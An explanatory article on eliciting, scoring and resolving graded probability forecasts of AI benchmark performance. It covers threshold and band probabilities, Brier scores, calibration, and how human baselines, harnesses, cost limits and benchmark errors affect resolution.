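# Graded Forecasts of AI Capabilities: Eliciting, Scoring and Checking Separate Probabilities for Successive Levels

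## What a graded forecast says

A graded forecast is a set of probabilities for successive levels of one capability by one date. A forecast about AI systems' mathematical ability, for example, might give one probability for a result close to the average person's, a lower one for a result that matches it, and a still lower one for a nearly perfect result. Many graded forecasts concern a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, because developers publish scores that can later settle the question. The tools for judging such forecasts are older than AI benchmarks. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, credit meteorologists with much of the methodology, and rain is still the standard example.

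### What a single yes-or-no question loses

A common way to ask about AI progress is "will AI solve X by the end of the year?" The answer then depends almost entirely on how X is defined. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for users of the online forecasting platform Metaculus, warns about this. Suppose the question writer defines solving X as scoring at least 95% on some benchmark. The answer is then no whether the best system rises from 30% to 94% during the year or stays at 30%.

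A single yes-or-no question hides differences between forecasts as well as between outcomes. Two people may both put 20% on "yes" while one expects a near miss and the other expects no progress, and the question gives them no way to record that disagreement.

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they split a continuous measurement into two groups. According to *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, a set of recommendations on pooling data from clinical trials, analysts can rarely justify treating a patient just below a cut-point as completely different from one just above it. The recommendations cite a pooled analysis of exercise during pregnancy, in which Ensor and colleagues found that dividing women into two groups by body-mass index lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data. That figure does not carry over to AI forecasts,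 but splitting a scale in two loses information there for the same reason, and adding categories helps in both cases. According to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, guidance for cancer researchers, the loss is greatest with two categories. A third and a fourth category recover some of the lost information.

Metaculus similarly recommends replacing questions that are too vague to settle with several testable ones. For "will the US decline as a world power?" it suggests asking about the country's GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. Any of these can change without the others. A graded forecast instead sets several thresholds on a single quantity, so its levels have a fixed order, and a system that scores 95% has also reached the 80% level.

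### Thresholds and bands

Take an invented benchmark on which the average tested person scores 80%. A forecaster considers the best score that any AI system will have achieved by the end of the year, and states three probabilities:

- 0.80 that it is at least 70% (just below human level)
- 0.55 that it is at least 80% (human level)
- 0.20 that it is at least 95% (fully solved)

The scores 70%, 80% and 95% are the thresholds, and the three numbers attached to them are threshold probabilities. Each is the probability that the score is at or above its threshold, so they overlap. The 0.80 includes the 0.55 for human level, which includes the 0.20 for a solved benchmark, so the three need not add up to one. Here they add up to 1.55, which is the number of levels, out of three, that the forecaster expects the score to reach on average.

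Subtraction removes the overlap between levels and gives a separate probability for each range of scores, called a band. If the chance of at least 70% is 0.80 and the chance of at least 80% is 0.55, the chance of a score from 70% up to 80% is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. The chance of a score from 80% up to 95% is 0.55 − 0.20 = 0.35. There is no higher level to subtract from the top one, so the chance of at least 95% stays at 0.20. The chance of a score under 70% is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

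| Band | Best score at year's end | Band probability | Probability of at least the band's lower edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short of all three levels | under 70% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Just below human level | 70% to under 80% | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Human level | 80% to under 95% | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Fully solved | 95% or more | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The band probabilities sum to one, because the score must fall in exactly one band. Adding them from the highest band down gives the threshold probabilities, so the two forms contain the same information. Gneiting and colleagues make the same distinction for continuous quantities such as wind speed, where a forecaster can give either a density, which shows how probability is spread over the possible values, or a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability of a result at or below each value. Band probabilities are a coarse version of a density, and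 threshold probabilities are a cumulative distribution added up from the highest value instead of the lowest.

A forecast that gives only a label and a number is ambiguous. On the figures above, "just below human level: 25%" and "just below human level: 80%" express the same belief, though they look like a large disagreement. The 25% is the probability that the score will land in that band, and the 80% is the probability that it will land in that band or a higher one.

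Readers can sometimes tell from the numbers whether a forecaster meant thresholds or separate bands. A list of 80%, 55% and 20% cannot describe separate bands, because it adds up to more than 100%. If the list is 25%, 35% and 20%, the levels cannot be thresholds, because human level would then be more likely than the easier level below it. A list of 40%, 30% and 20% passes both checks. The chance of reaching at least 70% on the benchmark is then 0.40 if the levels are thresholds, but 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.90 if they are bands. Readers can tell which is meant only if the forecast includes the words "at least" or "between".

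### Forecasts of a jump

A second forecaster gives 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20 to the same three thresholds. Both forecasters answer "will AI solve this benchmark?" with 0.20, but the second forecaster's bands are 0.75, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.20. This person expects either a breakthrough or very little progress, and puts only 5% on everything in between.

Researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities behave like that. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites three-digit addition as a striking case. A language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, so some of the apparent suddenness comes from the choice of models. Some may also come from the scoring. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language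 Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed apparently sudden abilities to the researchers' choice of metric. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mechanism formally. A model of scale s has an underlying continuous score Z, and the benchmark records only whether Z exceeds a threshold τ. Z can rise smoothly while the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 as Z crosses τ.

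Some jumps in performance remain under a finer measure. The same survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where performance rose sharply even when marking gave partial credit. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) included experiments on how well models trained on addition handled changes in length. The results still fell into two separate clusters when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error.

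A graded forecast can express an expectation of either smooth progress or a jump. Someone who expects a jump gives the middle bands very little probability, as the second forecaster did, and the final score is then evidence for or against that expectation. A score of 88% would count against the second forecaster far more than the first, although both gave "solved" a probability of 0.20.

### Resolution

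Resolution means deciding, under rules written in advance, whether the outcome reached a level. (Meteorologists also use the word, in an unrelated sense, for one component of a forecaster's average score.) Metaculus compares the rules to a legal contract on grounds of fairness. If two careful readers interpret a question differently, one of them is likely to score poorly through no fault of their own.

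When the levels are thresholds on one published number, that number resolves all of them. A best score of 83% means yes to "at least 70%", yes to "at least 80%" and no to "at least 95%". The rules still have to cover details such as whether 79.6% counts as 80% and which figure to use if two sources disagree.

A question can also resolve to yes earlier than it can resolve to no. The invented forecast is about the best score by the end of the year, so if a system reaches 80% in June, the human-level question resolves to yes immediately, but the 95% question can't resolve to no until the deadline. The levels resolved by the middle of the year will therefore lean towards yes, and a tally made then will make optimistic forecasters look more accurate than they are.

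Some questions never resolve to yes or no. Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts remain unclear, and as "Annulled" when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed. Neither counts towards scores. If the publisher of the invented benchmark withdrew it in August, a question about it would normally be annulled unless the rules had named a substitute.

### The Brier score of one event

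Once a level has resolved, the simplest measure of how well the forecaster did is the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no:

(p − o)²

A squared error of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and an answer of 0.50 gets 0.25 whatever happens. If the final best score is 83%, the first forecaster's squared errors are (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 on the lowest level, (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 on human level and (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 on the solved level. If the best score were 79% instead, the squared error on human level would be (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025. The ranked probability score scores the three levels as one forecast by averaging these squared errors over the thresholds.

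Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. His score has that property, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 0.55 and reports it can expect a score of 0.2475, while someone who believes the same but reports 1 can expect 0.45. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

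Brier's original version covers any number of mutually exclusive classes (bands) whose probabilities sum to one, and adds up the squared errors over all of them. For rain and no rain, it therefore counts each error twice and runs from 0 to 2, so scores from older papers need halving before they are compared with modern ones.

### Calibration and informativeness

A single Brier score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Whether or not an event given a probability of 0.55 happens, the result does not show that 0.55 was wrong. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) gives the example of 100 events, each with a prediction of 0.6, of which one expects roughly 60 to occur. A user can therefore estimate from calibrated probabilities how many events will occur, though not which ones. According to *A Game-Theoretic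 Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), for an uncalibrated weather forecaster, some bets seem favourable but end in a loss.

Calibration is nevertheless compatible with saying almost nothing. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day, and compare forecasters there:

| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
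| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | yes | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | no | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated, since it rains on half of those days. But this forecaster only repeats the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. The forecasts therefore lack informativeness, which is the degree to which forecasts separate the cases where the event happens from those where it does not. Foster and Hart measure this lack with a "refinement" score, and show that the average Brier score is the sum of the refinement score and a calibration error. The 50% forecaster's calibration error is zero, so the refinement score accounts for the whole 0.25.

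Brier had already worked through a similar case with real forecasts. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasters' varied probabilities scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, better than the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored.

Calibrated forecasts can differ in how much they help with decisions. In an example of Höltgen's, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 3, so carrying one is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds 0.25. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10. Someone who hears a forecast of 0.3 every morning carries the umbrella every day, for a total loss of 7. Someone else hears 0.6 on five mornings, three of which turn wet, and 0 on the other five, which all stay dry. These forecasts are also calibrated, but following them leads to a total loss of only 2. An AI forecaster would resemble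 the first case if they noticed that one benchmark in five is solved within a year of the question and answered 0.20 for every benchmark, regardless of difficulty. If the pattern holds, those forecasts are calibrated, but they don't show which benchmarks are more likely to be solved.

Gneiting and colleagues conclude that forecasters should make their distributions as concentrated, or sharp, as they can while keeping them calibrated. Without the calibration requirement, a forecaster could be sharp just by claiming certainty about everything.

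The forecaster in the last row of the table is poorly calibrated, saying 75% before days on which it always rains and 25% before days on which it never does. Yet this forecaster's Brier score is a quarter of the 50% forecaster's, because the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly. Foster and Hart point out that one can correct such forecasts in hindsight by replacing each stated probability with the frequency that followed it, which here changes 75% to 100% and 25% to 0%. The same correction leaves the constant 50% forecast unchanged.

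## Defining "just below human level", "human level" and "fully solved"

In the invented benchmark, the average tested person scores 80%, but real benchmarks rarely have one agreed human score. The ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs, have had several human scores. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions.

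### Which humans

The makers of the first version provided very little data on human performance. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%. For the second version, described in *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) paid 407 people to work through candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions. The participants solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. Other ways of counting, after the researchers had discarded unsuitable puzzles, give 66% and 75%. The headline human figure is 100%, because each puzzle in the final test sets was solved by at least two testers.

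A panel of people can score 100% on a set of puzzles even if no individual does. If ten people try every puzzle and exactly two of them solve each one, the panel scores 100% while the average person scores 20%.

The participants would probably have scored above the 62% average on the puzzles they attempted if they had been paid to persist. Chollet and colleagues counted any look longer than five seconds as an attempt, and they paid a $5 bonus for each solved puzzle. Because sessions were timed, participants who wanted the money did well to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones.

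*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead grades AI systems by percentile, and its 2024 conference version keeps the same cut-offs. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. These levels have a fixed order, as a graded forecast requires, but using them means measuring the percentiles. ARC Prize tested most ARC-AGI-3 games on ten to fifteen people, enough to estimate the median roughly but too few to estimate the 99th percentile. Comparing systems with skilled adults rather than all adults would matter a great deal on a test of research mathematics, but little on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues found no clear relation between performance and occupation or mathematical background.

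A task-based definition names the work, for example "finishes every game within the number of moves published in April 2026". Anyone can check whether an AI meets this definition without testing more people. Its weakness is that the meaning of "human level" depends on how the publisher chose the number. The practical solution is to use human data once to choose a threshold, then state that number in the question.

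### A baseline that moved

On ARC-AGI-3 the publisher changed the number after people had started betting on it. The scoring rules are in the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A system's score on one level of a game is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of moves the system made and h is the human baseline for that level. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game of five levels the last one counts for a third of the total.

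At the launch in March 2026, h was the second-best human result on each level. No level could earn more than 100%, so doing better than h on one level could not make up for falling short of it on another. To score 100% overall, a system had to match h on every level of every game.

A player can use fewer moves in total than the baseline and still score below 100%. In the comments on *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, one trader reported finishing an eight-level game in 469 moves, against a baseline total of 577, and scoring 76.6%. In an invented two-level game with a baseline of 20 moves per level, a player might take 5 moves on the first level and 30 on the second. The player's total of 35 beats the baseline's 40, but the first level's score is capped at 100% and the second level scores only (20/30)² = 44%. With double weight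 on the second level, the game score is 63%.

On 14 April 2026 ARC Prize changed both rules. The baseline became the median player on each level, and the maximum score for a level rose to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could decide whether a player matched the second-best result, and that one weak level could pull down the score for an otherwise excellent game. It puts the net effect at half a percentage point for both humans and AI. That figure is a poor guide to scores near the top, where the change matters most. In a game of five levels, a system that scores 115% on the first four can now take nearly 20% more moves than the baseline on the last and still score 100% for the game.

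Even the revised baseline is well above the average tester's performance, because ARC Prize takes the median only over players who finished the level. Its table for the 25 public games covers 342 plays, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players solved the easiest game, and 2 of 14 solved one of the hardest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on these games. OpenAI had a motive to find a low human score, since its own model had done badly, but the completion rate makes the estimate plausible.

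Chollet had defended the original baseline on Hacker News, posting as Francois. He pointed out that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or under-employed, rather than experts with PhDs. A forum user called momom2 objected that the metric comes close to recording only whether a system matches the best human. Both claims can be true, because Chollet was describing who took the test and momom2 was objecting to which of their results became the standard.

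The Manifold question resolves to YES if the test's makers judge that any model scored "at or above the human baseline" during 2026. After the April revision, traders put the chance at 16%. By then one trader had sold a NO position because the scoring rules had changed, and had mistakenly suggested that an AI system could now score up to 115%. The paper still limits each game to 100%, so the "above human scores" in the question's title are impossible, and "at or above" means exactly 100%.

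### Which harness

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, and published two results on the day of its launch, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

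The harness decides the answer for some thresholds and makes no difference to others:

| Threshold on ARC-AGI-3 | Standard harness: 62.7% | Provider Adapter: 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 48% (OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, on the easier public games) | reached | reached |
| At least 95% | not reached | reached |
| 100% | not reached | not reached |

A forecaster who had defined "solved" as 95% without naming a harness could not have settled the question. The market on "above human scores", which runs until 31 December 2026, is also ambiguous. Read literally, the question could resolve NO on a score of 99.9%, which is below the baseline. But ARC Prize, which created the benchmark, also gave grounds for YES by writing that Astra "matched and surpassed human parity". Its reason was that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels.

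ARC Prize prefers the minimal harness for comparing developers, and believes that a future general intelligence should manage under those conditions. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers. In July it reported that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old messages raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A forecast about progress over time is better settled by results from the Standard harness, since the conditions stay comparable, while a forecast about what people can do with AI products should allow the developer's normal settings.

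Scores achieved with a harness built for one test are harder to defend as evidence of general ability. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a specially engineered one. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Forecasters often think too late about whether to allow such harnesses. The creator of Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* ruled after trading had begun that general-purpose harnesses were allowed and ARC-specific ones were not. The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* raised the same problem three weeks after the benchmark's release and asked traders for suggestions.

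Naming the official leaderboard as the source doesn't remove the ambiguity. In April, ARC Prize's policy was to report official scores using one common prompt and no developer-engineered harness. By September it had decided to publish results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. A company's launch announcement is even less stable. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's embargoed draft listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, the live post listed it as 99.99%, and several other figures in the post changed after publication.

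### Time, money and reliability

Whether an AI system is above or below human level on the same tasks can depend on the time limit. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, showed this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks. The best AI agents at the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents, so a definition of "human level" on RE-Bench has to include a time limit.

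Cost matters in much the same way. Chollet and colleagues report that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. In Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, a trader argued that the 88% did not count because it broke the question's cost limit. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* decided, when asked, to ignore the compute cap. Either rule works if forecasters know it before they choose their probabilities.

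Requiring AI to match human cost would be a much stricter standard. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, so a "human level at human cost" question would have resolved to no despite the near-perfect score. The human cost also depends on what is counted, since ARC Prize also calculates the electricity equivalent of a player's brain, at less than a tenth of a cent per game.

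The definition of a level should also state how reliably a system must perform. ARC Prize ran Astra with the Provider Adapter at six settings of reasoning effort. The results were 96.7%, 98.0%, 98.4%, 98.4%, 98.6% and 99.9%, and the best did not come from the highest setting. Only the best run passes a threshold of 99%. The invented forecast is about the best score of the year, which favours developers who try many configurations. A question about dependable performance should use the average of several complete runs with the same settings.

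The definition of a level also depends on whether a demonstration is enough. The o3 preview's 88% was a demonstration, and the version that OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort. The preview would count for a question about "the best score by any system" but not for one about "a system available to the public". Benchmark scores don't measure actual use, so a forecaster who means that companies will rely on AI for some job needs evidence from those companies, such as the share of the work that they hand over.

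### Why "fully solved" cannot mean 100%

Benchmarks contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer loses the point, so the ceiling is below 100%. Suppose that a fraction f of the questions is faulty, and that a solver who gets everything right still receives credit on a fraction g of the faulty ones. The ceiling is then

1 − f(1 − g)

With 10% of questions faulty and credit on a fifth of those, it is 1 − 0.10 × 0.80 = 92%.

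The error rate can be far higher than that, as it was in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* gives the original estimates of its error rate as 7% to 10%. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected edition a month later, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of original problems with errors at 42%. According to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

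If a third of the original problems were impossible to answer correctly, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 67%. Someone who relied on the early estimates and defined "solved" as 90% would have been forecasting a score that no improvement in mathematical ability could reach.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, had a related fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% had test cases that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, which would put the ceiling near 84% if correct solutions to all 82 were rejected. The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI selected the 138 for their high failure rates. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the expected solution can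 pass a faulty test, so a score above the estimated ceiling may reflect memorization instead of skill.

To set the threshold for "fully solved", a forecaster can have experts check a random sample of questions. Suppose they check 400 questions on the invented benchmark and find 4 with faults that deny credit for a correct answer. The estimated ceiling is then 99%, but a standard 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%, so the true ceiling might be as low as 97.5%. A threshold of 95% is below that and leaves room for a few real mistakes. If the experts had found 24 faulty questions, the estimated ceiling would have been 94%, and a threshold of 95% would have been too high.

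On some scales, human performance is far below the maximum. On RE-Bench, the code each participant starts from scores 0, a strong reference solution by a human expert scores 1, and the estimated maximum is about 1.8. Only 24% of METR's eight-hour expert attempts reached 1, so it is a demanding human standard, but a system could reach it and still be far from solving the benchmark. A forecaster might put "human level" at 1 and "fully solved" at 1.7, about 95% of the estimated maximum. That maximum is less certain than one based on a count of faulty questions, because someone may find a better solution than expected.

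### How far apart to put the thresholds

Thresholds should be far enough apart that luck or measurement error is unlikely to carry a result across two of them. The first error to consider is in the human score. If the hypothetical human average of 80% came from 50 testers whose scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the true average could easily lie between 76% and 84%. A "just below human level" threshold of 78% might then be at or above the true human average, while a threshold of 70% would be clearly below it.

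The size of the test also limits how closely levels can be spaced. The corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, has 43 problems, so each problem is worth 2.3 percentage points. On a single run, "at least 96%" and "at least 97%" are the same level, because both require 42 correct answers.

Equal gaps in score may also reflect unequal gaps in ability. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that finishes every level scores 80% if it takes 12% more moves than the baseline on each, 50% if it takes 41% more, and 25% if it takes twice as many moves as the baseline. For a system that completes the games, a modest difference in efficiency separates thresholds at 50% and 80%. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI, but found that a leading model generally plays within the human range once it has understood a game. If so, most of the gap between a middling score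 and a high one comes from games the system has not understood. A forecaster could ask about the share of games completed, which is easier to interpret.

Bands of equal width avoid some of these decisions. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* divided the scale into ten bands of ten points each and assigned boundary scores to the higher band. This shows traders' expectations in more detail, but the boundaries don't necessarily correspond to human performance or to a solved test. Three or four thresholds, each chosen for a reason, are easier to explain, and more can be added between them where a forecaster expects the outcome to fall.

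### When the test changes, disappears or never runs

Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had no rule for revisions to the benchmark when ARC-AGI-3's scoring changed. The market's creator would have preferred to keep the original scoring, because people had already traded on it, but ARC Prize did not publish the private-game results in a form that anyone could rescore. The new scoring therefore applied by default. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that several of the games changed on the same day as the scoring, so the test would have changed even if the market had a rule keeping the original formula.

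Question writers can prepare for changes to a benchmark in three reasonable ways. They can accept whatever the publisher reports, which nearly always resolves the question but lets the meaning of the levels change. They can insist on the original version and annul the question if the publisher stops reporting scores for it. Or they can accept small changes and annul after large ones, which requires a definition of "large". The third rule suits most benchmarks, because publishers often correct a few test items and occasionally, as with FrontierMath, nearly half of them.

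If a test is withdrawn, the same rule should apply to all the levels. Suppose a system has reached 70% on the invented benchmark when the publisher withdraws it in August. Keeping the yes on the lowest level and annulling the other two would bias the record towards successes. Annulling all three loses some information but does not favour optimistic forecasters.

Individual results can also disappear. orrery.me lists a market on Astra's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Under the market's rules, a model does not qualify if its entry disappears before noon on the day after it first appears. The market resolves on the percentage displayed on the named chart, regardless of any unrounded data.

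If the publisher stops evaluating new systems in March, the leaderboard will still show March's best score on 31 December, and a rule based only on the leaderboard will resolve the higher levels to no, even if newer systems could reach them. The rules should require a minimum amount of testing or name another evaluator whose results count.

### The three levels as resolution rules

For the invented benchmark, with the year set to 2026, the shared conditions could read as follows:

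- The deciding figure is the highest overall score on version 1 of the benchmark's private questions that the publisher's leaderboard shows for any AI system. The system must complete its runs by 31 December 2026, and the publisher must post the result by 31 January 2027 and leave it up for at least seven days.
- The human reference is 80%, the average of the publisher's paid adult testers, who had two hours and no AI assistance. Later human testing does not move any threshold.
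- The system answers without human help, within two hours and at a cost of no more than $1,000 for the whole test. It may use its developer's general-purpose harness. A harness or model built specially for this benchmark does not count.
- The score is the average of three complete runs with the same settings. The displayed figure counts to one decimal place, so 79.9% does not reach 80%.
- A demonstration is enough. The developer need not have released the system.
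- If the publisher changes the scoring formula, or changes or removes more than 5% of the questions, only scores on version 1 count. After a smaller change to the questions, scores on the new version count as well.
- All three levels are annulled if the publisher withdraws version 1 or stops scoring systems on it before the deadline, or if it tests fewer than five new systems during 2026.

Under those conditions, the levels are:

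- Just below human level: the deciding figure is at least 70.0%.
- Human level: the deciding figure is at least 80.0%.
- Fully solved: the deciding figure is at least 95.0%, against an estimated ceiling of 99%.

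## Ways of asking for the probabilities

Once the question writer has set the levels and the deadline, the forecaster only has to supply a probability for each level. Other ways of asking leave a different part blank. A graded forecast links a level, a date and a probability, and a question writer can fix any two of them and ask for the third:

| Fixed | Asked for | Question about the invented benchmark | Answer |
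| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level and date | Probability | What is the probability that the best score will be at least 80% by 31 December 2026? | 55% |
| Date and probability | Level | What score does the best system have an even chance of reaching by 31 December 2026? | about 82% |
| Level and probability | Date | By what date is there an even chance that some system will have scored at least 80%? | mid-November 2026 |

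The 55% appears in the invented forecast, and the 82% follows from that forecast by a short calculation. Getting the date requires one more answer from the forecaster. We assume here that the forecaster gives a 35% chance that a system reaches 80% by the end of June.

### Asking for a probability, a level or a date

Asking for a probability suits events with a firm deadline and detailed rules. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with more than 330 AI experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One LEAP question asks for the probability that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks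 Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2%, 40% and 80%. His first number is low because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication. A proof would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027.

Each of these probabilities can be scored directly with the Brier score when its deadline arrives, but the question writer has to guess which levels will be uncertain. If the best system on the invented benchmark already scored 69% in January, nearly everyone would give "at least 70%" a probability close to 1, and the answers would not distinguish between forecasters.

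Asking for a level avoids that guess. In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's "80% time horizon", which is the length of task an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The institute would have learned much less by asking about thresholds of 10 and 20 hours.

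The level form also reveals disagreements that a badly placed threshold hides. Mayland's median for the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide in 2027 was 2.2%, and the expert median was 7.3%. Mayland and the median expert might both have said "very unlikely" if asked about a threshold of 20%. But a median alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, so the question should also ask for at least two other quantiles, such as 25% and 75%.

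Asking for a date helps people who have to plan, and it is the usual way to ask about distant events. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked several groups of experts "by what year" they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that high-level machine intelligence exists. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers across all groups were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

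Respondents need the "never" box because someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that the event will never happen has no 90% date to give. Dates also have no upper limit, so a few very distant answers can raise the average a lot. The mean of the 50% dates in this survey was 2081, 41 years later than the median. Date forecasts also take a long time to check, because a forecaster whose 50% date is 2040 has made no claim about 2027 that anyone could score.

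A date question becomes a graded forecast when it covers several levels. In *Forecasting extreme labor displacement*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2020) asked people who attended three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI systems would be able to automate 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do. At even odds, the median forecast was 25 years for the 90% level and 50 years for the 99% level. If the survey had asked only about "nearly all human tasks", respondents could have had either level in mind.

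The same respondents also answered the reverse question, estimating the share of tasks that AI could automate by a fixed date. Their median estimates were 40% in five years and 60% in ten, which puts the 50% level somewhere between those dates. Asking both ways is an easy way to check whether people understood the levels.

### Chips and contracts

Some forecasters find it easier to move objects than to name probabilities. Give a forecaster 20 chips, each worth 5%, and ask for all of them to be placed on the bands. For the invented benchmark the result would be:

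| Band | Chips | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| under 70% | 4 | 20% |
| 70% to under 80% | 5 | 25% |
| 80% to under 95% | 7 | 35% |
| 95% or more | 4 | 20% |

The probabilities sum to one without any arithmetic, and the forecaster can see the shape of the forecast and adjust it. Nobody can mistake a band for a threshold, because each chip lies in only one band. However, the method seriously distorts the probabilities of rare outcomes, since someone who believes that a band has a 2% chance must give it either 0% or 5%. With 100 chips the smallest step is 1%, but placing them takes longer.

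The Forecasting Research Institute has used bands, without the chips, for a question that isn't tied to a benchmark. Panelists spread probability over the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. For AI's impact by 2040, experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which add up to a 70% chance of at least level 8. These figures can be added because they are means. Medians of band probabilities often don't sum to 100%, even when each panelist's probabilities do.

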